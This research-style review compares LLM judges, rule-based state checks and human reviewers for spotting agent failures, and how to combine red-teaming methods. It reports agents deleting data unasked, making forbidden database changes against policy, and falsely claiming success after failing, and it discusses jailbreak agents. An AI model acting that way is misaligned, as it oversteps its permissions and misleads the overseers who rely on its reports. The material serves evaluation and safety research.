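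The judges' explanations did not reliably show which author traits influenced their verdicts. The author's age almost never appeared in the explanations, although it influenced the verdicts. Ethnicity appeared in 46% of one Qwen model's explanations but barely affected its decisions. A team can check a judge for this kind of bias with the same method as for job applications, by submitting each text twice with a different author label and counting how often the verdict changes in each direction.

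## Who can tell that an agent's actions went wrong?

Comparing a system's data before and after a task is the surest way to detect an unwanted change, as long as someone has specified which changes are allowed. An LLM judge that reads the record of an agent's actions can detect a skipped step that doesn't show up in that data, but many judges approve most of the failures they review. People usually set the standard for scoring both methods, although two careful readers of the same record often disagree.

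### A deleted calendar entry

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant what time her dentist appointment is on Thursday. The assistant checks her calendar and correctly replies that it is at 3 p.m. While in the calendar, it also deletes the entry for her lunch with a friend, without being asked.

Someone who reads only the question and the reply can't detect the deletion. A program that compares the calendar before and after the task finds an entry missing. An LLM judge or a person reading the record of actions can see the delete command. Small changes to the story alter who can see the problem:

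| What happened | Reply | Calendar before and after | Record of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant deleted the lunch | Looks fine | Entry missing | Delete command |
| It deleted the lunch, then put it back | Looks fine | No difference | Delete and create commands |
| It deleted the lunch, but the record omits the command | Looks fine | Entry missing | Looks fine |

The second case matters because the friend may have received a cancellation notice. A state check can also be too narrow. One that confirms only that the dentist appointment is still at 3 p.m. passes all three cases.

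Neither the calendar nor the list of commands shows whether the deletion was allowed. If the woman had told the assistant last week to remove anything that clashes with a medical appointment, it may have done the right thing. To check the deletion, a program needs that permission written as a rule, and an LLM judge or human reviewer needs to know about the instruction.

### Judging by the reply alone

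Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much a judge misses when it reads only the agent's final reply. The test used 400 runs from a simulated customer support desk. Of these, 100 were correct, and a program made the other 300 by changing one step in a correct run to introduce a fault. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, including issuing a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible.

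A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, shown only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the kind of fault. But it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the text was identical. Recall alone can therefore make a judge appear to detect faults that it can't see. To avoid this, testers also have to show the judge the correct version of each run.

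With the full record and an instruction to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply, where it caught only 9 of 50 invented promises to the customer. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faults but also flagged every correct run.

A rule-based program caught every fault of four kinds but none of the other two kinds, for which it had no rules. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that caught all 50 faults of one of the missed kinds, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that had passed the original rules. Unlike the simulated agent, real agents don't follow a fixed script, so their faults may also be harder for a judge to recognise.

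### Four evaluators, one set of conversations

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared several methods on tau2-bench, a collection of customer service tasks. In each one, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database. Im ran 90 airline and shop tasks 24 times each, with two agent models and different safeguards, and scored all 2,160 conversations in four ways:

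- The benchmark's built-in scoring compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the agent's commands.
- The same judge reads the company's policy as well.
- An action check compares two facts: whether the task called for any change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel a booking that can't be cancelled under the airline's policy. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The built-in scoring and the action check fail the agent, while the LLM judge passes it.

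The judge and the built-in scoring gave the same verdict on only 56.2% of conversations, because the judge was far more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the built-in scoring failed, and failed only 17 that the built-in scoring passed. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain the disagreement. The action check agreed with the built-in scoring on 76.1% of conversations and with the judge on 78.2%.

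To find out which evaluators were right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change and 55 in which it had done everything correctly. Im also tried stronger judges on the same 120. The agreement figures below are weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
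|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Action check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |

The judges in this table read whole conversations. In the main experiment, Im had shortened long ones to fit a limit, but restoring the missing text hardly changed GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts. The disagreement probably arises mainly because the judge sees a smooth conversation and doesn't know what the database should look like at the end. Reading the policy made almost no difference to the weaker model, and it made the stronger one so strict that it marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

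The action check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but the definition of a forbidden change guaranteed this result. Im counted a change as forbidden if people judged it wrong and the answer key expected no change, and the action check flags every change that the answer key doesn't expect. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The action check caught 24 of those, compared with 40 for the built-in scoring and 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy. In most of the conversations the action check missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

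It is more informative that the action check raises few false alarms and needs no model, only one yes-or-no answer per task. A company could write that answer in advance for some kinds of request. This would be harder for a request such as "cancel my flight", where the right decision depends on the ticket.

None of the four methods was good at telling whether the agent had followed company policy. They agreed with people on 60% to 67% of conversations, less than the 69% they would have scored by calling every conversation compliant. State checks are especially weak here because an agent can break a rule and still end up with the right data. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8% to 17% of the data changes in the airline tasks broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

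Other researchers have also found that judges struggle on this benchmark. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim success after failing. Im reports that it tested judges on 9,876 records and measured how often they could tell a failed conversation from a successful one. The best score was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The labelled set has only 11 forbidden changes. All the judges were OpenAI models, so other models might do better or worse. Im and one colleague did the labelling.

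### How often people agree about actions

Im's two labellers agreed in 84% of conversations on whether the agent had done the task correctly, and in 75% on whether it had made the right decision about changing data. They agreed in only 65% on whether it had complied with the policy, although both had the policy in front of them. After they met to clarify the rule and labelled again, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.31. Uncertain labels may therefore explain some of the automatic methods' poor results on policy compliance.

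People also disagreed in the validation of *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system for testing agent safety. Two people read each of 160 records and gave the same verdict on 80%. A GPT-5.4 judge agreed with the individual human verdicts almost as often, 78% of the time. When both people agreed, the judge matched their verdict 85% of the time.

More specific instructions may help. The judges in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) received notes on how to grade each part of a task, and their agreement with human raters reached a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. This is much better than the result when Im's judges received the whole policy, but the comparison favors the notes because the researchers counted every case that people found ambiguous as agreement with the judge.

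### When the answer key is too strict

A program that compares an agent's work with an answer key can also reject correct work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 records of agents doing web tasks such as shopping and searching for information. An expert reviewed each record, and the researchers compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and the original benchmarks' built-in rules.

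The rules were right about 83.8% of the tasks they marked as successful, but they marked only 55.9% of the tasks that experts considered successful. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the rule rejected this because it accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park".

The judges made the opposite mistake more often than the rules did, marking failed tasks as successful. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, recognised 83.1% of the successes, but about 30% of the tasks it marked as successful had actually failed. The published figures imply that the rules passed about 4% of the failed tasks, compared with 13% for this judge. But about one in seven of the tasks the rules marked as failed had actually succeeded, compared with one in 15 for the judge.

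Strict rules can change which agent ranks higher. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. Under the rules, the success rates were 25.6% for GPT-4o and 29.5% for Qwen2.5-VL.

Judges often went wrong because they relied on the agent's own description of what it had done. In one task, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge concluded that it had made the purchase.

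Lù and colleagues also asked judges whether an agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, a problem similar to the deleted lunch. The GPT-4o judge caught 91.7% of these cases, but only 7.7% of its flags were correct. The published percentages imply that 72 of the 1,106 test records contained such an action and that the judge flagged about 860 records to catch 66 of them. Random flags would have been correct 6.5% of the time, so the judge's flags were barely better than chance. A judge based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was correct in 14% of its flags, but it caught only about a third of the cases.

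Both judges are now old models, and the question was vague, since almost any extra click could have a side effect. A list of permitted changes would make the question much easier to answer.

### Judges that never saw the action

A judge can't detect a deletion if the delete command is missing from the text it reads. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, found this fault in a pipeline built to judge agents' individual steps. The program that converted each agent's record into plain text copied the agent's messages but left out every command, because the commands were in a separate field. Agents often act without writing a message, so 53 of the 60 steps under review appeared blank.

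The pipeline's own checks didn't detect the problem. Each file matched its recorded hash, a code computed from the file's contents, but a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. The records also passed checks by two separately written programs.

Xia and colleagues put the commands back and compared five judges' verdicts on 60 steps, half of them wrong and half correct. Each judge reviewed each step twice. The table shows how many of the 30 wrong steps and 30 correct steps each judge flagged as wrong both times when the text ended at the step under review.

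| Judge | Wrong steps, commands missing | Wrong steps, commands restored | Correct steps, commands missing | Correct steps, commands restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

On every blank step, Opus answered at least once that it couldn't decide, while the other judges often guessed. Luna, Terra and Qwen flagged slightly more of the wrong steps when they couldn't see the commands, so recall alone would have given a team no reason to suspect a problem. The problem shows up in the false alarms on correct steps. The judges also differed in their prompts and settings, so the table isn't a clean ranking of models.

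The pipeline was built to test whether judges flag more errors when they can read what happened after a step, and the missing commands distorted that result too. For Opus, the later text seemed to add 15 flags on wrong steps, but it added only 2 once the commands were restored.

A similar fault interfered with the safeguards in Im's experiment. A second model had to approve each database change before the agent could make it, but that model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the customer's order status came at character 950. The second model couldn't confirm the status, so it rejected a legitimate change five times, and the safeguard then ended the conversation. Im didn't measure how many other conversations the character limit affected. Forbidden changes occurred in 11.1% of conversations without the safeguards, and adding the safeguards did not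 significantly reduce that rate.

To detect such faults, Xia and colleagues recommend putting a message with no text and one command through the pipeline and checking that the command comes out at the other end. They also recommend testing whether the pipeline stops when they break each requirement on purpose, try to continue after a failed check, or alter a file after it has passed. The controls they added stopped 18 of 19 planted faults before any text reached the judge, and the other fault had no effect. However, they developed these controls on the same 30 records and chose the pipeline because they already knew it was faulty.

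### What 100 records can rule out

Some judges do much better than the ones above. In the validation of *SynChain*, an LLM judge agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 agent records, with a kappa of 0.911. It raised four false alarms and missed no attacks. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports similar agreement in two audits, 94% and 98%, and all the errors were again false alarms.

These judges probably had an easier task than Im's. In *Defense-as-Skill*, reviewers compared each record with a specific attack target and a visible sign of success. Deciding whether an agent sent a particular file is simpler than deciding whether it handled a customer correctly.

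The judge missed no attacks in the *SynChain* sample, but it could still miss some elsewhere. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the 100 records contained a real attack, and the agreement and kappa fit only 32 or 64. A judge that misses 4.6% of attacks would have a 5% chance of catching all 64, and a judge that misses 8.9% would have the same chance of catching all 32. The sample is therefore good evidence that the judge doesn't miss as many as one attack in five, but the true rate could still be about one in 20, or one in 11 if there were only 32 attacks. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 real attacks with no misses.

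False alarms matter more than one would expect from the 96% figure. Four false alarms on 36 or 68 harmless records give a false positive rate of about 11% or 6%. If the judge caught every attack but only one record in 20 contained one, about a third to a half of its flags would be correct. The sample does not prove that the judge is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss an attack. If both errors were equally likely, four errors would all be of the same type 12.5% of the time.

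Results from even a much larger sample would apply only to the kind of record sampled. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) tested the same judges on four collections of agent records. One judge, GLM-5.2, missed 12% of the unsafe records that it scored in one collection and 69% in another. The human reviewers in *SynChain* would also have missed any attack that left no trace in the material they read.

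## How much does a second method add?

How much a second method adds depends on how many failures it catches that the first one misses. Two methods that each miss half of all failures could together miss anywhere from none to half of them.

No published study appears to have compared LLM judges, testing agents and people on the same set of vulnerabilities covering all four kinds. Existing studies each cover part of that comparison. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests judges on outputs from earlier attacks, so it can't show which method provokes the most failures. Mulla and colleagues compare people who automate with people who don't, but a signed token shows whether each attempt worked, so nobody has to recognise a failure. Alotaibi and colleagues use language models both to attack and to judge. They count the lack of human labels as an advantage because the method can then run at any scale, but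 it also means there is no human result to compare with.

Full detection profiles therefore have to be pieced together from studies with different targets, attacks and definitions of success. In a direct comparison, LLM judges and human reviewers would both assess every output provoked by the testing agents and by people. With two sources of outputs, two types of reviewer and four kinds of vulnerability, that makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 detection rates, and each needs enough failures to be reliable.

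Even then, the human figures would depend heavily on who took part. Nasr and colleagues point out that most entries in an open contest may come from inexperienced people or from people who repeatedly submit the same thing.

### When both methods miss

Software engineers worked out the theory of combining methods long before language models existed. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, start from the idea that some faults are harder to find than others, and that a fault one method finds hard may be easy for another. For each fault, a method has some chance of missing it. Averaging these chances over all the faults gives the method's miss rate. If, for any particular fault, one method's result doesn't affect the other's, then:

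chance that both miss = A's miss rate × B's miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures whether the two methods' chances of missing a fault rise and fall together. It is positive if A and B tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to catch the faults the other tends to miss.

Suppose half of a chatbot's weaknesses are jailbreaks and half are biased decisions. Method A misses 10% of the jailbreaks and 90% of the biased decisions. The table shows the results of combining it with each of two possible second methods.

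| | Jailbreaks | Biased decisions | All weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B misses, if it has the opposite pattern | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Both miss | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| B misses, if it has A's pattern | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Both miss | 1% | 81% | 41% |

Each method misses half, so their joint miss rate would be 50% times 50%, or 25%, in both cases if they missed vulnerabilities independently. The actual rate differs from 25% by the covariance, which is −16 percentage points for the opposite pattern and +16 for the same one.

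When the same method is run twice, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. Two runs therefore never find more than independence predicts, and they find less whenever some weaknesses are harder for that method to find than others. In the example, running A twice leaves 41% of the weaknesses unfound, and A would need 17 runs to do as well as one run each of A and B.

Adding a different method isn't always better than running the same one again, though. Suppose A misses only 10% of jailbreaks and 20% of biased decisions, while B misses 90% and 80%. Their strengths are still opposite, but B is so weak that adding it to A only reduces the share of missed weaknesses from 15% to 12.5%, while a second run of A would reduce it to 2.5%. Littlewood and colleagues prove that one run of each is better when the team has no preference between two runs of A and two runs of B.

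### Code readers and testers

The paper applies the theory to an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists planted eight faults, taken from real projects, in each of two simulated programs. They taught some computer science students to look for faults by reading the code and others by running tests. The analysis covers 27 readers and 36 testers. Nobody did both jobs, so the paper uses the formula to calculate the results for combinations.

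| Who looked for the faults | Missed in Program 1 | Missed in Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, assuming independence | 19.4% | 21.7% |

One reader and one tester made the best pair for both programs, even though testers did worse than readers on their own. Mixing the two helped more in Program 2, where readers and testers had trouble with different faults. Readers missed one fault 15% of the time and testers missed it 94% of the time, while for another fault the miss rates were 81% for readers and 28% for testers.

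Littlewood and colleagues also sorted the 16 faults into two classes, according to whether they involved the labels for train routes, and used only the average miss rate for each class. A detection profile contains this kind of information. For one reader and one tester, these averages predicted that the pair would miss 18.8% of faults, compared with 18.9% from the full data. For two readers, they predicted 20.7%, compared with 24.4% from the full data. The prediction for two readers was too low because the averages hide the hardest faults in each class, which a second reader is also likely to miss.

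A profile with four kinds of vulnerability may therefore be a fair guide to combining unlike methods, but it will overstate the benefit of repeating one method. The near-perfect match could also be luck, since there were only 16 faults. The match would not hold for an LLM judge and a human reviewer who both recognise most insults but miss those in an unfamiliar dialect.

These figures give every fault equal weight. The paper repeats the derivation with each fault weighted by how often it makes the program fail in use, and the same results hold. However, the weighting can change which method looks better, because a method that finds many faults may do little for reliability if those faults rarely cause failures.

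### Running the same method again

*AJAR* reports results for two jailbreak agents on 200 requests. The newer agent failed on 48 requests and the older one on 70. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 17 requests, but both failed on 23. Adding the older agent therefore reduced the number of requests that never succeeded from 48 to 23, a large gain but slightly smaller than independence predicts.

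*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated runs add when language models look for flaws in ordinary code. Five configurations of Claude models scanned each of ten small JavaScript applications five times with identical instructions. The study compared their reports with those of Snyk Code, a scanner that follows fixed rules and gives the same output every time.

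When a model found a flaw on the scanner's list, it usually found it in every scan. Of the 158 matches, 134 appeared in all five scans. The models also made 161 reports that matched nothing on the list, and 80 of those appeared in only one scan. Repeating the scan therefore added few known flaws but many unconfirmed reports.

A different model can find flaws that repeated scans with the same model miss, and the clearest case is Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting. It matched the same 25 flaws in all five scans and never reported the insecure connections or the missing protection against forged requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the missing protection every time and the insecure connections in 80% of cases, but it also made many more unconfirmed reports.

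Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, whose scanner supplied the list of correct answers. The scanner therefore scores perfectly by default, and the models' scores measure how well they agree with it. This matters less for the results on repetition, which compare each model with itself.

### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between two methods can also give a rough idea of how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose testing agents find 40 weaknesses in a shop's assistant and people find 25, with 10 on both lists. People found 10 of the agents' 40, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all the weaknesses, their 25 must be a quarter of the total, so there are about 100:

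estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 25) / 10 = 100

The two lists contain 55 different weaknesses, which leaves about 45 that nobody has found.

Biologists use this formula to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* gives the formula for defects that inspectors find in software documents. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates this use to 1992. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains that teams can use the estimate to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Published examples of its use in AI red teaming are hard to find.

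The simple formula requires every weakness to be equally easy to find, which is rarely true. If the methods complement each other, their findings overlap little, and the formula overestimates how many weaknesses remain. If they have the same blind spots, both find the easy weaknesses, and the large overlap makes the estimate too low. The following figures apply the earlier example to 100 weaknesses, of which each method finds 50.

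| How the methods relate | Found by both | Different weaknesses found | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Opposite strengths | 9 | 91 | 278 | 100 |
| Same blind spots | 41 | 59 | 61 | 100 |

If the two methods share blind spots, the estimate is that only two weaknesses remain when there are 41. This is the more dangerous mistake because it encourages a team to stop searching. If the methods have opposite strengths, the estimate is that 187 remain when there are nine, so the team wastes effort on a search that is almost finished.

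Chance also makes the estimate less certain. If there were 100 equally detectable weaknesses, agents who found 40 and people who found 25 would usually share between 6 and 14 of them, which would put the estimate anywhere from about 71 to 167. The counts also have to be of weaknesses, not attacks, since 50 stories that exploit the same gap are one discovery. The estimate leaves out any weakness that neither method could find, such as a bias that only shows up in matched pairs when nobody sends them.

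Studies of software inspections found that capture-recapture estimates can be too low or too high. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates are substantially too low. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used real defects in requirements documents from a student project. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

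Low overlap between two methods' findings does not by itself show that the methods are complementary. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which agents that coordinated and agents that worked separately found surprisingly few of the same flaws, and concludes that the two approaches are complementary. They may be, but two unrelated methods that each find 50 of 500 flaws would share only about five by chance. The small overlap could mean that the code has many more flaws than either group found.

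### Combining verdicts

Confirmed discoveries are simple to pool because a second method can only add to the list. Verdicts are harder to combine because two judges can disagree about the same output, so the team needs a rule for deciding. Accepting a flag from either judge raises recall but keeps the false alarms of both. If the team requires both judges to flag an output, it avoids most false alarms but loses every failure that either judge misses.

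In a hypothetical example, two judges review the same 1,000 replies, 100 of which are real failures. Each judge catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies.

| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Either judge, errors independent | 96 | 88 | 52% |
| Both judges, errors independent | 64 | 2 | 97% |
| Either judge, errors often shared | 90 | 63 | 59% |
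| Both judges, errors often shared | 70 | 27 | 72% |

In the last two rows, 10% of the failures are missed by both judges, and 3% of the harmless replies are wrongly flagged by both. If the judges' errors were independent, these rates would be 4% and 0.25%. Because the judges share errors, accepting a flag from either one catches 10 more failures instead of 16, and requiring both flags leaves 27 false alarms instead of 2.

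The best rule for a team depends on how it uses the flags. If people check every flag, they can remove the false alarms, so accepting a flag from either method makes sense as long as there aren't too many to read. False alarms do more damage if the flags go straight into a published success rate or cause a testing agent to stop searching.

Whether to require flags from both judges or accept a flag from either matters more when one judge flags flaws more readily than the other. *Security Is Relative* (2026) used several small models to judge whether code was vulnerable. Gemma-3-12B had 66% recall and 83% precision, while a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had 88% recall and 69% precision. The paper doesn't report how often they erred on the same code, but their recalls imply that requiring both flags would catch between 54% and 66% of the flaws, and accepting either would catch at least 88%.

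*SoK* tested a more elaborate combination, a multi-agent judge that examines a reply in several rounds and looks separately at aspects such as the instruction, the answer and the attacker's goal. It had an F1 score of 0.99 against human labels, compared with 0.90 for Llama Guard, which was 47 times faster and used about an eighteenth of the tokens. The 0.99 is surprisingly high, since the human annotators agreed with each other only to a kappa of 0.84. The two judges also had the same kappa, 0.80, so the multi-agent judge's advantage may be smaller than it appears from the F1 scores.

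Voting among LLM judges can't correct an error they all make. When Hung and colleagues compared several LLM judges with people on 20 samples of their research-themed jailbreak, every judge reported too high a success rate. The rate was too high by 25 percentage points for attacks on GPT-5, for example, and by 15 for attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges largely agreed with one another, so a team that used one to check another would have found little wrong. Extracting the relevant content from the long academic answers before judging them helped more. It lowered the success rate that GPT-5.2 reported for attacks on GPT-5 from 90% to 70%, within 5 points of the human figure. These gaps are rough, because each of the 20 samples accounts for 5 points.

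Another option is to divide the questions between methods instead of having them vote. *Claw-Eval* (2026) combines fixed rules with an LLM judge to grade agents. The rules check the exact commands for safety violations, and the judge handles questions that no rule can settle. The researchers then tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could grade more than 2,000 records alone. They gave it the conversation, every command and the grading program's source code.

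Gemini missed 12 of the 27 safety violations and 15 of the 118 robustness problems that the combined system had caught. In some cases, it gave reasons to excuse what the agent had done. With the full system logs, Gemini still missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. The combined system caught those violations because it ran the rules. The comparison counts only problems that the combined system caught, so it can't show whether Gemini found any that the rules had missed.

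### A test of independence

Nuclear and aviation engineers had a strong reason to care whether errors are independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority when the versions disagree. The method is extremely reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

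Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

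Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight versions failed.

In the published counts, an average version failed on about 700 cases in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13. Adding a second version therefore eliminated more than 98% of the undetected failures, provided that someone investigated whenever the two disagreed. If the versions had failed independently, the pair would have failed together less than once in a million cases.

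Many of the shared faults came from the problem itself, not from contact between the students. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others missed one possible arrangement when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Versions from both universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with other versions.

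Knight and Leveson warn that they tested only one small program and that their result doesn't mean N-version programming never works. Some of the method's supporters criticised the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it. How much extra versions help has become a practical question again because language models can write them cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Language models can also provide extra reviewers cheaply.

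### Eighty agents and one test

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case in which the extra reviewers were all language models. Agarwal used agents to look for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents reported that OpenSSL leaked whether a tampered message had decrypted into the correct format. An attacker who learns this about many messages can sometimes work out the contents of an encrypted message.

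Ten agents assigned to check the claim all judged it correct, including one that used a stronger model as the final arbiter. The paper also says that more than 80 agents endorsed it, although elsewhere 80 seems to be the number of agents on the whole OpenSSL project. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, then compiled the library and ran three test cases. Two of them should have produced different responses if the claim were true, but the responses were identical, so there was no leak.

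All the reviewers had wrongly assumed that a correctly formatted result must contain the real key. When a message has been tampered with, the result contains a wrong key, which then fails a later check in the same way as a badly formatted result. Reading the code again didn't expose the mistake because each new reader made the same assumption.

The agents also made the opposite mistake, unanimously rejecting a real flaw in lcms2, a colour management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. Agarwal overruled them and had another agent search instead for other dimension settings that would trigger the flaw. It found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number. When Tal and colleagues scanned one application, all 25 model scans reported a database flaw that the rule-based scanner had missed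 and that is probably real, but all 25 scans of another application reported a database flaw in code that never contacts a database.

Two studies that Agarwal cites suggest why agreement can be weak evidence. One found that when two language models are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time, and that more capable models share more errors. In the other, LLM judges recognised 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Even if 14 such judges decided independently, a majority would accept almost every invalid output. Letting a minority of judges veto an output worked about twice as well as combining all 14.

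Using a model from another developer can help, as Maloyan's mixed committees also suggest. In one of Agarwal's projects, a model from a different family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that reviewers from the first family had approved. These cases show that such errors happen, but we can't estimate how often from them, because Agarwal worked alone, changed the procedure along the way and never tested its parts separately. Across all the projects, the reviewing agents rejected about 135 of 171 suspected flaws, and nobody knows how many of the rejected flaws were real.

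After the OpenSSL mistake, Agarwal required a practical test before reporting any security flaw. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to rerun the attack and check the refund ledger or the calendar. No such test can establish that a joke is demeaning, so for such failures a team still depends on people who miss different things than the judge does.

A test can also be wrong. In Agarwal's work on another encryption library, wolfSSL, a program written to demonstrate a leak appeared to succeed, but it had detected its own calculation rather than anything the library did. A team testing the shop's assistant could make the same mistake if its setup script issued a refund and its check then found that refund in the ledger.

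## How should a limited testing budget be divided?

Agents should make most of the attempts, because each attempt they make costs little. People should spend their time writing the rules, checking a sample of the verdicts and looking for kinds of failure that nobody has listed, because agents and judges do these tasks badly. The evidence supports this division of labour better than it supports any exact split of the money.

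In the shop's case, people would first write down what the assistant must not do, with examples of borderline replies. Testing agents would then attack the assistant thousands of times, and an LLM judge would sort the replies. People would check some of the replies the judge flagged and some it passed. One or two human testers would also attack the assistant, and the agents would try variations on any weakness they found and confirmed.

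Each handover reduces one kind of error and can pass on another.

| Handover | Error it reduces | Error it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| People give agents and judges the rules | Agents and judges use different definitions of harm | Nobody tests for a harm missing from the rules |
| Agents give the judge their results | Testers make too few attempts to provoke a rare failure | Fifty versions of one weakness look like fifty weaknesses |
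| The judge gives people sorted outputs | Reviewers run out of time before they reach the failures | Nobody reads the failures that the judge passed |
| People return checked verdicts | False alarms count as successes | Reviewers who saw the judge's verdict repeat its mistakes |
| Human testers give agents their confirmed finds | Agents keep using a few familiar attacks | Agents concentrate on the new find and neglect other areas |

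Mistakes in the rules are the hardest to catch later. If the shop forgets to forbid invented discounts, the judge and the human reviewers will both correctly mark a reply offering one as breaking no rule.

### Checking what the judge passed

Suppose the agents produce 20,000 outputs and the judge flags 500. People read 100 of the flagged outputs, chosen at random, and find that 80 are real failures. The judge's precision is therefore about 80%, so about 400 of the 500 flagged outputs are real failures. This check gives no information about the other 19,500 outputs.

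Red-teaming studies often measure false positives but not missed failures. Wei and colleagues, whose program found more vulnerabilities than three experts, report six measures of its performance. These include a false positive rate, which experts estimate from a sample, but not a rate of missed failures.

To look for missed failures, people could read 300 of the 19,500 unflagged outputs, again chosen at random. Even if they found no failures, there could still be many. If 1% of the unflagged outputs were failures, a sample of 300 would contain none with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. The approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate among unflagged outputs is therefore 1%, or 195 missed failures. When a sample contains no failures, dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked gives this approximate limit.

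How much 195 missed failures would matter depends on how many the judge caught. If it caught 400, its recall is at least about 67% (400 / 595). But if only 10 of its 500 flags were real, its recall could be as low as 5% (10 / 205). The same clean sample is therefore fairly reassuring when the target fails often, but almost useless when failures are rare.

If the reviewers find one failure among the 300, the best estimate is 65 missed failures, and the upper limit rises to about 300. These limits also assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only 80% and find no failures in the 300, the upper limit is about 1.25%, or 244 missed failures.

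Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or about 20 missed failures, requires reviewing 3,000 outputs without finding a failure. At the 54 seconds per short excerpt that Schroeder and colleagues measured, this would take 45 hours, compared with 4.5 hours for 300 outputs.

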